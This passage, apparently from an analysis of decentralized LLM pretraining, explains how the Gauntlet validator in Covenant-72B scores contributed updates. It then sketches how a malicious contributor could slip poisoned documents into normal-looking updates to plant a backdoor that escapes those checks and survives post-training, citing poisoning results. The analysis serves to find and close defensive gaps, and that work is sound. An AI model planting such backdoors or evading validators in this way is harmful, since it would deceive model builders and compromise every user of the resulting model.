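| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Anyone with eight high-end processors |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | Anyone |

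An approved list keeps strangers out but says nothing about what an approved participant sends. Covenant-72B instead checks contributions with a system called Gauntlet. A validator adds a contributor's update Δ to the current model w and measures how much this reduces the prediction error L on a small sample of text D:

score = L(w, D) − L(w + Δ, D)

The validator scores only some contributors in each round and keeps a running ranking. It checks that all contributors are online and working from the current model. Each contributor has its own assigned text, and an update that improves the model more on random text than on the assigned text gets a negative score, which discourages copying. The system scales the highest-ranked updates relative to their median length, so that no single update dominates, and then averages them.

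These checks are well suited to catching idle, faulty or copied work, and the scaling blocks simple model replacement, but none of them tests for a backdoor. A malicious contributor could train on its assigned text, mix in a few poisoned documents and send an update of normal length. The update would still improve predictions on the assigned text, so the contributor would score well and, in the first Gauntlet run, would have earned tokens. The contributor could repeat this in every round, and limits on update length protect least against repeated attacks.

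Agora divides the model into stages on different machines, which pass intermediate results to one another, so a malicious machine could tamper with those results as well as with its own parameters. The design treats contributors as unreliable mainly because they join and leave without warning.

A backdoor planted during pretraining could persist in the finished product. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining text planted a backdoor that survived clean fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. After all three stages, a model with four billion parameters still issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. If 20 contributors did equal shares of the training, one of them could poison 0.1% of the total text by poisoning 2% of its own, assuming that averaged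 updates behave like pooled data. Later training can sometimes deactivate a backdoor. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean preference training did so in a 1.7-billion-parameter model, but that backdoor was planted during fine-tuning, not pretraining.

In open pretraining, unlike in federated learning, the validator can read the training text, so it could repeat a random sample of contributors' work and compare the results. This would expose anyone who had trained on something else, although rounding differences between machines would let an attacker make small changes undetected. Each check would take as much computing as the original work. Repeating the work would not help if an outsider had poisoned the public text, because honest training would then produce the backdoor too.
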